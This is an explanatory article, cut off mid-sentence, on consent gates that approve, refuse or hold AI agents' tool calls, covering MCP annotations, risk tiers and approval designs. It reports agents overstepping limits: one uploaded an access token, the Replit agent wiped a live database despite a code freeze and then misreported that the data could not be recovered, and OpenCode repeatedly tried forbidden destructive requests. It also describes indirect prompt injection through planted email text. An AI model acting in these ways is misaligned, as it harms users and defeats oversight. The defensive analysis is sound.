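# Consent Gates on AI Agent Tool Calls: What Read, Act and Reveal Permissions Can and Cannot Control

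## What a consent gate is and where it sits

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, read a file, run a command or send a message. The model only produces text. Another program, called the host, runs the model, carries out its calls and shows prompts to the user. The host can be a chat application or a coding assistant, for example. Since a call can delete a file or send a message in the user's name, many hosts check calls before running them. This check, called a consent gate, lets a call through, refuses it, or holds it until someone approves.

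A consent gate controls the tool calls an agent makes. The model reads the text those calls return, and that text influences its next call. Much of the difficulty with consent gates arises because controlling the calls doesn't control the text.

### One turn of an agent

Suppose an assistant in a company's purchasing office has five tools, which let it search mail, read files, fetch web pages, send mail and fetch a stored password. The user asks it to summarize this week's emails from suppliers and reply to one from a packaging firm about a delivery date.

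The host sends the model this request along with a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. Here the function is a mail search, and the arguments are these senders and the last seven days. Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes this division of labour as the basic contract, in which the model emits a request and other code acts on it.

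Now the host checks the call. Searching mail changes nothing, so the gate lets the call pass and the host runs the search. The search returns a tool result, here the text of a dozen emails. The host adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, including the original request and the model's own call. (In Anthropic's interface, the result travels in a message with the user's role, inside a block that marks it as tool output.) The model then proposes another call, perhaps to open a price list that one supplier mentions, and later a call to send the reply. The gate holds the call to send, and the host shows an approval prompt, a dialog with the recipient and the text. The user agrees and the host sends the email. Once the model has no more calls to make, it writes the summary and the loop ends.

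A consent gate sits after the model has proposed a call and before the host runs it. Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval* likewise describes approval as a pause on one individual call before the tool executes. A sandbox instead limits what a running program can touch, regardless of who approved it. Teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin make the same distinction between what an agent can touch and when it must ask, which is the question a consent gate addresses.

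The result comes back by another path, and the basic loop does not hold it for approval. A person who approves a mail search can inspect the query but not the emails, because the host has not fetched them yet. To check results as well, a host needs a second mechanism. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one component judges calls before they run and can block them, while a separate probe scans results before they reach the agent. When the probe flags a result, the agent still receives the text, with a warning attached.

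Some calls never pass through the host's gate. Anthropic can run a few tools, including web search and web page fetching, on its own machines, and the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's application is notified of the call. In these cases, the application gives permission earlier, when it enables the tool. In the purchasing example, the host runs all five tools itself.

### Hosts, servers and the Model Context Protocol

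The purchasing assistant needs code that connects it to a mail account, a disk, the web and a password store. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools, can provide these connections. In MCP, the application is called the host, and a service that offers tools or data is called a server. The host contains a separate connector, called a client, for each server. One server might offer both mail tools, and another might offer the password store. MCP is widely used. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the current revision on July 28, reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits.

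Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorization decisions. The host also keeps the full conversation, while each server receives only the context it needs. This makes the host the obvious place for a gate. A check built into the mail server alone could not detect that a figure in an outgoing message came from a confidential file on another server.

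A host's developers decide whether to build a gate and how good to make it. The specification's overview states that hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool, but the "must" is in lower case, and by the document's own convention key words carry their formal meaning only in capitals. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, nevertheless read the sentence as a requirement. Under the capitalized wording in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which is weaker, there SHOULD always be a human who can deny a call. The same page has separate recommendations that hosts show the user a call's inputs before sending it and that they validate results before passing them to the model. The Model Context Protocol overview acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles itself.

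A server can still add its own check. Under the July revision, it may respond to a call with a request for more input, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, welcomed this as a way for Supabase's tools to confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data.

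### Three outcomes, three deciders

Li and colleagues formally describe an agent's run as a sequence of calls c₁, c₂, and so on. For each call, the gate returns ALLOW, DENY or ASK based on the call, the current policy π and the user's earlier answers. The gate has two conflicting aims. It should never return ALLOW for a call that π does not cover, and it should return ASK as rarely as possible because people tire of prompts.

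An agent can keep working after a user refuses a tool call. If a Claude Code user declines a call and adds a comment, Claude Code passes the comment to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the model reads it before its next call.

The answer may come from a fixed rule, a person or a model. Fixed rules are lists of patterns to allow, ask about or refuse, and the order in which the host checks them can change the outcome. Claude Code checks the patterns to refuse first, then those to ask about, then those to allow. Docker's configuration for its own agents puts the patterns to allow ahead of those to ask about. If the purchasing office has allowed all mail tools but also written a rule to ask before sending, Claude Code's order would prompt the user, while Docker's would let the mail go without asking.

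When the rules don't decide a call, a person or a second model (an automated reviewer) can. Hosts often use several deciders in sequence. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a call first goes through hooks, which are scripts that the developer attaches. A hook can refuse the call, but if it approves, the rules on refusing and asking still apply. A function that the developer supplies can then decide any call that is still undecided.

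Requiring a human decision before access is an old idea in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) uses the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives people an occasion to judge whether the access is needed. The paper also sets out the principle of complete mediation, under which a system checks every access to every object for authority, and designers are suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. An allow rule, a standing permission that lets matching calls run without a prompt, is such a shortcut.

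### Read, act and reveal

Few users would tolerate a prompt for every call, so hosts sort calls by how much harm they could do. Three tiers are enough for a working scheme. The read tier holds calls declared to fetch information without changing anything. The host may have only the tool author's label, called a tool annotation, as evidence for that declaration. The act tier holds calls that send a message or change something, such as a file, a database or an account. The reveal tier holds calls that pass protected information across a boundary.

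Products group tool calls differently and use other names. AWS describes a server for the Valkey datastore with read, write and admin tiers. The write tier permits changes but blocks destructive operations such as wiping the store, and the admin tier requires both a server setting and a confirmation for each call. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* assigns every tool a risk tier, such as "Read Only", and the tier determines whether the system permits a call and whether it logs it. Anthropic sorts Claude Code's built-in tools by type and requires approval for two types, shell commands and file changes.

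Schemes that rank tool calls by the damage they can do handle disclosure poorly. The Valkey division puts reading at the lowest risk level, and would do so even for a store full of customer records. A clearer example is the tool read_secret, which returns a stored secret to the agent. PolicyLayer's *read_secret*, an entry in a vendor's registry of tools, lists it under "Read" with the risk class "Low", but further down rates the severity as high because the data are secrets. The low rating reflects that the call changes nothing, and the high rating reflects that it gives the agent a credential.

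Reveal works in two directions, which need different checks. The first is inward, when a secret enters the text the model reads. Once the host has added a password to the conversation, any later call could send it elsewhere, so the check is whether the model needs to read the password at all, and often it doesn't. By default, tsafe, a tool for managing secrets, lets an agent list the names of stored keys without their values and run a command with a chosen secret in its environment, so the agent can use a password without asking to read it. A separate tool that exposes values, tsafe_reveal, stays off until someone enables it.

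In the other direction, private data goes to an outside party, which is exfiltration if that party should not have it. Whoever checks an outward call has to look at the recipient and the content, because the tool's name doesn't show either. For example, the same send-mail function can confirm a delivery date or give away a customer list.

The purchasing assistant's tools fall out as follows.

| Tool | What a call does | Tier |
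|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Returns messages that match a query | Read |
| Read file | Returns the contents of a file | Read |
| Fetch web page | Returns the text at a web address | Read |
| Send mail | Sends a message from the user's account | Act; also reveal (outward) if it carries private data to an outsider |
| Fetch stored password | Returns a password to the model | Reveal (inward) |

Fetching a web page is the hardest tool call to classify as read, act or reveal. It changes nothing for the user, but it sends the address to someone else's machine, and an address can contain data.

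### Four reasons a call can be dangerous

Suppose the assistant proposes to mail the company's full price list to an outside address. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and any of them could explain this one.

The call could be overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behavior. In that case, the model has understood the task but goes further than the user authorized, adding the price list to make the reply fuller. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases, including one in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. The call could also be an honest mistake about what it will affect, for instance if the model takes the outside address for a colleague's. Or one of the supplier emails might contain a planted instruction to send the list, which is prompt injection. Finally, the model might be misaligned and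 pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

The call looks the same in all four cases, and Anthropic's remedy in each is to block it. A gate has to establish whether the user authorized this particular action, but it does not have to diagnose the cause of the call. The instruction "answer the packaging firm" does not authorize sending out the price list.

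Unlike the other three, prompt injection enters through inbound text, which is everything the model reads that the user did not write, including tool results, web pages, files and tool descriptions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in inbound text so that the agent follows them. The attacker needs no access to the host and never addresses the model directly. An email to the purchasing office is enough, because it can reach the model through a mail search that any sensible gate would allow.

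Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about a compiler on a commercial timesharing system. The compiler had permission to write to its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user told it to send debugging output to the billing file in that directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own license and the user's command, and could not specify which one it was using. The purchasing assistant is in much the same position when it has access to the user's mail account and reads a stranger's email. A gate that checks only whether the assistant may send mail repeats the operating system's check, which let the compiler overwrite the billing file.

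## How tool calls are sorted into tiers

Sorting a call into the read, act or reveal tier requires knowing what the tool does. The host's developers can work that out for the tools they build in. For a tool on somebody else's MCP server, the host has a name, a written description, a list of the arguments the tool accepts, and any annotations the server's author added.

### The four MCP annotations

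The Model Context Protocol (MCP) introduced tool annotations in its March 2025 revision. A tool's author can set a display title and four true-or-false labels. An MCP blog post from March 2026 lists the default for each label and gives an example of how a host might use it.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the approval prompt if true |
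| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning before the call if true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties | True | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

The first three hints mostly help a host decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call. openWorldHint also matters after the call, and it is the only one of the four that is relevant to incoming text.

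By default, a host should treat a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data and reach outside the company. If the purchasing office's mail server has no annotations, the host should treat a mail search the same way as a call to send mail. The server's developer has to set readOnlyHint to true before the search can run without a prompt. The protocol's designers made annotations optional to keep servers easy to write, and many servers have none. Some hosts also apply the defaults more strictly than others.

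openWorldHint is probably the hardest to set correctly, because "external" can mean anything beyond the user's machine or anything beyond the company's network. A mail search reads only the company's own mailbox, so an author might reasonably label it as closed. But strangers wrote many of the messages in that mailbox. Model Context Protocol advises hosts to treat anything a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content, which doesn't help if the author considered the mailbox internal.

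### Labels from untrusted servers

A malicious server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem during the review of the original proposal. He thought the information would be very useful if it were trustworthy, but wondered what a host could do with a flag known to be unreliable. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title.

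The designers compromised by keeping the labels and calling them hints. The Model Context Protocol specification requires, this time with a capitalized "MUST", that hosts treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each host decides how far to trust a given server. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, written for Java developers, is closer to Hosmer's position. It states that hosts should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

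The defaults make Hosmer's position stronger than it first appears. Each of the four labels already starts at its most cautious value, so an author can only repeat that value or relax it. A host that applies the defaults and ignores an untrusted server's labels therefore gives up some convenience but no protection. (A host that doesn't apply the defaults is in a different position, since an author's warning that a tool is destructive might be the only one it gets.)

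In practice, hosts rarely distinguish between trusted and untrusted servers, although the compromise depends on that distinction. Most trust any server that has been installed, so a company's own server and one that an employee found online get the same treatment. The Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts use labels from untrusted servers for information only. If a company needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data, it should get that from a sandbox or from limits on network access.

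### What the labels leave out

None of the four annotations marks private data, so the reveal tier has no label of its own. For example, the tool read_secret returns a stored secret to the agent. An honest author would label it read-only and safe to repeat, and also closed if the secrets are in a local store. These are the most lenient labels available, and a host that relies on them could give the model a password without asking the user. The specification recommends that hosts ask for confirmation on "sensitive operations", but it has no annotation for marking an operation as sensitive.

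openWorldHint also combines two different risks. A web search brings in text from strangers and an email takes text out to them, yet both tools get the same label. The host would want to treat them differently, since a search result may contain planted instructions and an outgoing email may contain private data. A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent has, and a label on one tool can't capture that.

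Developers have proposed labels to fill some of these gaps. Five proposals were open in March 2026, three of them for single labels called secretHint, unsafeOutputHint and trustedHint. GitHub and OpenAI wrote a broader one on trust and sensitivity after finding gaps while using MCP in production. Judging by *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, a contribution to the sample code by kapil8811, this proposal would let a server declare what kind of sensitive data a call involves (health, personal or financial data, or credentials), where its inputs and outputs go, and how severe the outcome could be. If these labels were accurate, a host could use them to recognize a reveal call in either direction.

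Unlike the existing four labels, a label for secrets would make the check stricter, so a host could act on it without trusting whoever wrote it. But a malicious or careless author could leave it off, and if hosts assumed that every unlabelled tool returned secrets, they would bring back many of the prompts that tiers are supposed to remove. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, had a more general objection to an early draft of another proposal, for a wide-ranging set of governance labels. He couldn't tell how a host would behave differently on receiving them.

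As of late November 2026, Model Context Protocol's index of proposals listed none of the annotation proposals as accepted or final. The approval procedure partly explains the slow progress. An interest group with members from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cloudflare discusses annotations, but the *Tool Annotations Charter* allows it only to make recommendations. The *SEP Guidelines* require a working group, or in exceptional cases the core maintainers, to sponsor a proposal before formal review. An interest group can't sponsor a proposal, but it can start a working group to do so. The maintainers close any proposal that goes 180 days without a sponsor, and its supporters can revive it only by finding one.

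Trust and sensitivity labels are also missing from the priorities in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap, updated on November 16. The roadmap's item on annotations concerns a separate set that marks the intended audience and priority of a piece of content. The next release of the specification is due on March 30, 2027, and the review window closes two and a half months before that. The maintainers may still include work that the roadmap leaves out, but the four existing hints will probably be the only ones in that release. A company that runs both the server and the host doesn't have to wait, because MCP lets it attach its own metadata to a tool, though other companies' hosts will ignore that metadata.

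### How products assign tiers

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses the annotations directly and treats a missing one as a risk. According to a third-party guide, *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), it checks readOnlyHint first and may approve the call automatically if the value is true. Otherwise, it checks destructiveHint, and a value of true always leads to an approval prompt. It checks openWorldHint last, and true also leads to a prompt. Any remaining call falls under the user's configured approval policy.

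The order of these checks matters for a tool that fetches web pages, because its author can fairly label it read-only. According to the guide, Codex then never checks openWorldHint, so text from the open web can reach the model without a prompt or a flag.

Cloudflare's WriteGuard works on the server side because Cloudflare didn't want to depend on controls in the host, which vary between products and which users can switch off. The owner of a server assigns each tool one of four tiers. On Cloudflare's server for GitLab, a platform for managing code, the tool that reads a proposed change is Read Only, and WriteGuard passes the call through unchanged. The next tier, Minimal Impact, covers actions such as adding a reaction. Commenting on the proposed change is a Contained Write, so WriteGuard marks the comment as an agent's work and logs the call. Merging the change into the main code is Critical,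 because a merge at Cloudflare typically triggers a deployment.

Cloudflare has also disabled the merge tool through a setting separate from its tier. If an agent that was asked only to review a change tries to merge it, WriteGuard blocks the call and records the attempt without prompting anyone for approval. An employee who wants the merge has to do it another way.

AWS's Valkey server sorts tool calls into three tiers by type of operation. According to AWS's *Guardrails and tracking usage*, the read tier is always available, and an operator can start the server in a read-only mode that removes the other two. GitHub also offers a read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on. This sorting is crude, but it means the host doesn't have to judge each change.

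| Scheme | What decides the tier | Strictest treatment | Tool without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, per *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* | Annotations by the server's author | Approval prompt every time | Counts as a risk |
| WriteGuard (Cloudflare) | The server owner's choice for each tool | Block | No default given; every tool is meant to have a tier |
| Valkey server (AWS) | The kind of operation | Off by default; once on, confirmation for each call | No default given |

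Designers can reasonably disagree about where a call belongs. In Cloudflare's sample configuration, a tool that sends email is a Contained Write, the same tier as a comment on a code change. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* puts email in a much stricter tier, with publishing grades and deploying software, where a person has to approve the exact action. The lecture sorts calls into five tiers by how much the effect matters and whether anyone can undo it: observing, reversible changes to local material, reversible changes to shared material, consequential external effects, and destructive or irreversible effects, which require two people or an emergency procedure. For the purchasing assistant, the lecture's placement of email seems safer, since nobody can take back a price list once a competitor has read it.

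### Calls that don't fit one tier

A shell is a tool that runs whatever command the model writes. One command lists a folder, another deletes it, and another uploads it to a stranger's server, so calls to the same tool can belong to any tier. An accurate label has to cover the worst the shell can do, so a host that follows the label will ask the user for consent even to list a folder. Interpreters for languages such as Python cause the same problem.

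A host can try to sort the commands instead, but a command's text may not show its effect. The UT Austin lecture describes how, in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a database update called db:push despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The update erased records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies from the live database. The records could be restored, although the agent claimed otherwise. The same command might have been harmless on a test database. Nothing in its text showed that the agent's single credential worked for both development and production.

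Code can also take actions that never reach the gate. As the lecture points out, a script's request to a university's grading system isn't a tool call, so no permission rule applies to it. The host checks only the call that started the script. A standing permission for an interpreter therefore covers nearly everything that the sandbox and the available credentials allow. Model Context Protocol warns that a single planted instruction could cause any agent with unrestrained shell access to exfiltrate data, whether the shell came from an MCP server or with the host.

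Labels can be unclear for such tools even when software computes them by rule. StackOne, which supplies connectors for agents, derives annotations from the effects that a connector's author declares. A tool is read-only if all its effects are reads or searches, and destructive if any effect is a deletion. One of StackOne's examples is a tool that runs queries and whose declared effect is "execute". The rules label it neither read-only nor destructive, although many query languages can delete records as well as fetch them.

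Other tools change tier with their arguments. The same function can read a delivery note or a file of passwords, depending on the path. If one tool can list, read or delete messages depending on an "action" argument, its single label has to allow for deletion, so the host will also prompt for harmless listings. The tool's author can fix that by splitting it, as Cloudflare does with separate GitLab tools for reading, commenting and merging. Splitting doesn't help when the risk depends on a value such as an email's recipient. A host can limit approvals by argument, and the MCP interest group is considering labels that change from one call to the next. A draft proposal called Tool Resolution deals with checks before a call, but MCP hadn't accepted it by late November.

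Some reads have side effects. Searching a mailbox might mark messages as read, and opening a web address can confirm or cancel a subscription. Cloudflare counts marking a notification as read as a change with minimal impact, but MCP has no label for a negligible change. A careful author would set both readOnlyHint and destructiveHint to false, and under the Codex scheme the tool could then trigger a user prompt whenever it reaches outside the local system. Labeling the same tool read-only avoids the prompt, so authors have a reason to be less careful.

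### Permissions that users set themselves

All these schemes apply the same tiers to every user, but people want different things from an agent. Suppose a product lets its agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. That rule would be too strict for someone who books through a small travel service and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. The example comes from *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions.

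The search started from influential papers on agent security and followed citations from April to early June 2026, which produced 30 candidates. Nine were excluded, some because their rules applied to a whole product and others because they described no concrete system or dealt only with standalone models. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed papers, 12 preprints, and one open-source software project without a paper.

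Michael and Roesner classified each system by how the user states a policy, how the system turns it into internal rules, and how it enforces them. For example, a purchasing clerk might write, "Never send price lists outside the company." In one system, a model could translate this sentence into a formal rule, and ordinary code could check each call against it. Another system might have a model judge each call. Five of the 21 systems predict a policy from the request or other context instead of asking the user for one.

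Twelve of the systems try to minimize the user's work, 11 express policies formally, and 12 enforce them without leaving the decision to a model, but none does all three. Only six treat third-party tools as possible adversaries, the case in which a false annotation matters most. A partly different six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

The researchers also tested five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Using new accounts, they granted access to a Gmail account or a folder where the product allowed it, gave the agent tasks under each available setting, and then tried to withdraw that access. They found that the products tended either to prompt the user constantly or to let a model decide in ways the user could barely see or control.

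ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and users could not give it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. Claude had elements of both. With the setting "Needs approval" on, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the call required no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. When asked about it, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of how the product works, but the log is stronger evidence. The user had chosen a setting that should have produced a prompt, even if a tier scheme might sensibly allow a change as small as a draft without one. The only stricter setting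 blocked the tool entirely.

Five agents from two companies are a small sample, and because all five are closed-source, Michael and Roesner could only infer how the agents make decisions. The products may also have changed since the summer. Still, the survey identifies a practical problem with tiers. A product can sort calls carefully and then give the user only one switch for all of them. Codex's automated reviewer was more transparent than Claude's, as it is off by default and has a visible setting. But that setting applies to every tool in the session, so a user can't have a model review file reads while personally approving outgoing email.

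## What a gate enforces and what one approval covers

A consent gate can stop only the calls that pass through it, so it can't stop the requests that an approved script makes on its own. Similarly, when the host sends an approved mail search to another company's server, the host can't control what that server does with its own access.

A rule therefore holds only if the agent's action has to go through whatever enforces the rule.

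### Four kinds of limit

An office that wants to keep its price lists inside the company could write that rule into the model's instructions or have the host check each outgoing message. It could also run the assistant in a sandbox that blocks most files and network addresses, or give it a mail credential that the mail service accepts only for messages to colleagues.

| Limit | Who enforces it | What it can check | What it misses |
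|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Nobody outside the model | Anything the office can put into words | Whatever the model does anyway |
| Check in the host | The host | The tool and its arguments | Actions that aren't tool calls |
| Sandbox | The operating system or a network filter | Files, programs and destinations | Harmful requests to a permitted destination |
| Credential scope | The remote service | The operations and data that the credential covers | Misuse of anything within that scope |

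AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, a guide for companies that build agents, warns against relying on written instructions alone, because nothing outside the model would stop a planted prompt from invoking a tool. The guide ranks companies on five levels of maturity. At the lowest level, agents have blanket access, and only their own reasoning limits what they do. At the second, each agent has its own identity, with permissions for the tools it needs. At the fourth, a gateway blocks any call that its policy doesn't allow, and a person reviews high-risk changes.

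The host and the network can check different things, so it helps to have both. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design that Cloudflare published, Silverlock points out that the host can tell a read from an update and restrict a call's arguments. A network filter can usually see only where a connection goes, but it also covers connections that scripts open. Silverlock wants the two to fail independently where possible, so that the network's rules still apply to a call that exploits a bug in the host. However, they share one policy in this design, and both have to block if the component that holds it fails.

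Credential scope limits what an agent can do even if the host and the sandbox let everything through. In the Replit case, a single credential worked for both the test and the live database. If the credential had covered only the test database, the live database would have rejected the update. Silverlock proposes issuing a new, narrower credential for each task, such as permission to read three named tables for the next ten minutes. The credential works only together with a key that the host holds and the model never receives, so a stolen copy is useless by itself. This is a vendor's proposal and comes without an evaluation, but its parts mostly rest on existing standards.

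### A rules file against a gate

Many software teams put a short rules file in a project's top folder and treat it as a control on coding agents. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word file of this kind on four agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Dhuri deposited the hypotheses and analysis code in an online archive before the run, and switched off the agents' permission prompts to measure the file's effect alone.

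In the first part, the agents did programming tasks in small repositories, and Dhuri scored their code with tests the agents couldn't see. Each agent worked without a rules file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length.

The second part gave three of the agents a chance to break a rule. In one set of repositories, a service rejected the agent's request while the documentation listed an old route marked "do not use". Another set had a powerful access token in a file that the task didn't need, next to instructions for a destructive operation. A third contained a planted instruction to send the agent's token to another address, and a fourth included a recommendation for a made-up software package. In this part, the rules file had an extra rule about the boundary being tested.

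Dhuri also built a gate for every set except the package set. This gate was a filter that checked each request to the service against a fixed list of forbidden requests. It sat in front of the service and prompted nobody for approval, so it was closer to a network filter than to a consent gate in the host. It would have caught a forbidden request from a script as well as one from a tool call.

The agents made a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs were OpenCode's, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In one run with the file, OpenCode tried the destructive route seven times, then noted in its final message that it lacked the second person's confirmation the rules file required. With the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

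The file may have made OpenCode less likely to use a token it had found. OpenCode used the token in all five runs without the file, but tried to use one in only one of five runs with it, and the gate blocked that attempt.

The file's largest measured effect was unintended. One line told agents to require a special key, which prevents duplicate operations, for any request that might be repeated. Another told them to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI added the key to operations whose tasks hadn't mentioned it, and its score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri accepts that Codex's reading was defensible and the line was badly written, but a control shouldn't depend on how each agent interprets it.

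This experiment can't show whether a rules file makes agents less likely to cross a boundary. In the three sets that had a gate, an error in Dhuri's script left it on for both the runs with the rules file and the runs with no file, so nobody knows how many would have succeeded without it. Each condition had only 15 runs at each boundary, below the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set for any verdict. One person rated all the agents' messages, and the repositories were small and artificial. The gate's perfect record is also partly due to the setup, because Dhuri knew in advance which requests to forbid.

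Other studies that Dhuri cites suggest that wording can greatly change what agents do but can't guarantee compliance. In one, agents followed the current code over an outdated instruction file in 4.2% of choices, and in 91.4% after a single sentence was added. In another, compliance was 67.0% when the rules in such files were only in the prompt, and 88.3% when a tool called ContextCov turned them into checks outside the model. The purchasing office should still tell its assistant to keep price lists inside the company, because that will probably reduce the number of attempts to share them, but it shouldn't rely on the instruction to stop them all.

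### What an approval can name

"Allow once" covers a single call. "Always allow" creates an allow rule, and what the rule names determines which calls it covers. If the rule leaves something out, the agent can change it without asking again.

| Detail the rule can name | What happens if the rule leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Tool | Every tool on the same server may run |
| Arguments | An approved search can look anywhere |
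| Destination | An approved email can go to anyone |
| Session | The approval carries over to unrelated conversations |
| Time or number of uses | The approval outlasts the task |
| Agent | Another agent can use the approval |

In many hosts, an approval specifies only the tool. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code and Cursor have fairly detailed permissions for their built-in tools but offer little more than "Allow once" and "Always allow" for the same function on an MCP server.

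Suppose the purchasing assistant has a file search tool and needs the packaging firm's agreed prices to answer the firm's email. It asks to search the Suppliers folder, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "Always allow". An hour later, the assistant searches the user's entire home folder, which also holds salary records. The host runs this search without a prompt because the approval applies to the tool, whichever folder it searches.

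Restricting the rule to one project doesn't necessarily limit what the tool can search. In Claude Code, as Li and colleagues explain, a project setting only determines where the agent must be working for the rule to apply, so a user who meant to approve one folder has approved every folder the tool can reach.

### Approvals with a boundary

Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that sits between the host and its MCP servers, to make an approval cover roughly what the user had in mind. It turns each call into a boundary with four parts:

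φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩

Here lᵢ is where the data comes from and lₒ is where it goes. Each can be an exact file, its parent folder, the local disk, the internal network, the public internet or the model's own context. The label τ records whether the data is sensitive, and E is the set of effects, such as reading, writing or deleting. The search of the Suppliers folder becomes ⟨parent, context, not sensitive, {read}⟩.

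If no earlier decision covers the call, ConLeash prompts the user with several options of different breadth. For the search, these might be this file only or anything in the Suppliers folder. ConLeash saves the user's choice as a rule with its own boundary, φ′. A later call passes without a prompt if its boundary lies inside the approved one:

φ ⊑ φ′ ⟺ (lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′) ∧ (lₒ ⊑ lₒ′) ∧ (τ ⊑ τ′) ∧ (E ⊑ E′)

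The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". An exact file is narrower than its parent folder, which is narrower than the local disk. Reading alone is narrower than reading and writing. All four conditions must hold. A second search of the Suppliers folder meets them all, so it runs. The search of the home folder fails the first condition because the local disk is broader than the approved folder, so ConLeash prompts again.

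Two folders can have the same label, so a rule can also store a path. Permission for the Suppliers folder then doesn't extend to a Personnel folder next to it.

ConLeash also lets users write prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending files from outside a project to external recipients. It translates them into rules that no later approval can override. To enforce these rules across several calls, ConLeash tracks sensitive data as the agent copies or compresses it.

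ConLeash compares boundaries using ordinary logic, which takes about 8 milliseconds. Its decisions are predictable only once a language model has assigned the labels. Labeling takes 4.69 seconds per call without caching, and a wrong label can lead to a wrong decision.

In the first of three tests, Li and colleagues ran ConLeash on a benchmark of 984 sequences of calls, based on 13 real MCP servers. It let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond an approval or broke a prohibition. These figures probably overstate how well ConLeash works, because a model generated the sequences and the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether the labels are right. ConLeash got every step right in 82.6% of the sequences that involved several servers, compared with 96.1% of those that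 involved only one.

The second test used 1,435 calls from 50 real sessions by six developers at two companies. The researchers found 291 boundary crossings, and ConLeash detected 278 of them. "Always allow" detected none because it ignores a call's arguments. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. The researchers counted crossings by ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, so not every crossing was dangerous.

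Sixteen people tried ConLeash alongside ordinary prompts. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the ordinary prompts, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. Each lasting permission in ConLeash had a boundary, which makes the higher rate less worrying than it would normally be. ConLeash also correctly translated 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote, but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

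ConLeash's threat model excludes malicious MCP servers, a compromised operating system and attacks on ConLeash itself. The exclusion of malicious servers matters most for the purchasing office. ConLeash works from a tool's description and arguments, so a malicious search tool could copy files elsewhere while its calls stayed inside an approved boundary. ConLeash also doesn't support time limits such as "allow for today".

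### Approving exactly the action that runs

A well-drawn boundary is of little use if the user never gave the approval, or if the host runs something other than what the user approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for a sound approval. A compromised agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs.

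An agent that asks "reply yes to continue" in its own chat fails the first condition, because anyone who can write in that chat can answer. The second condition resembles a European rule for online payments, which requires the code a customer enters to be linked to the amount and payee shown on the screen. Changing either one invalidates the code.

An approval can fail the second condition in several ways. The arguments may change after the user approves them, the agent may use one approval twice, or the description the user read may have left something out, even though the call itself never changed. Preventing the first two requires what Kodathala and colleagues call effect binding, and preventing the last requires trusted rendering.

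They built a gateway called ASU, on a machine that the agent can't reach, to provide both. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway rewrites it in a standard form, Δ, with full file paths and a declared type for every argument. It then computes a digest,

h = SHA-256(Δ),

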